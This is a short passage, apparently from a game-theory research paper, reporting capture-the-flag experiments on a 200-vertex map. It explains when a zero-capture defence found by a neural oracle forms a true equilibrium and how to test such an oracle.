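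In the capture-the-flag experiments, the program stops when the metagame's value no longer changes much and the attacking side has no new policy to add. Over ten random starting positions on the 200-vertex map, the average number of captures fell from 1.40 with the full map visible to 0.65. In some trials, the defence did not improve. In some of these, the starting positions already decided the result. In others, the researchers could not tell whether no better defence existed or the oracle had failed to find one.

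When the result is zero captures, however, the defence can't improve, because no defence can do better than zero. The attacking side can't improve either, because its oracle checks all three policies and is therefore exact. The pair is then a true equilibrium even though a neural network found the defence, as long as the simulated payoffs are accurate.

Most games have no such known limit on the payoff, but a user can test the oracle by training it against an opponent with a known weakness and checking whether it finds that weakness.
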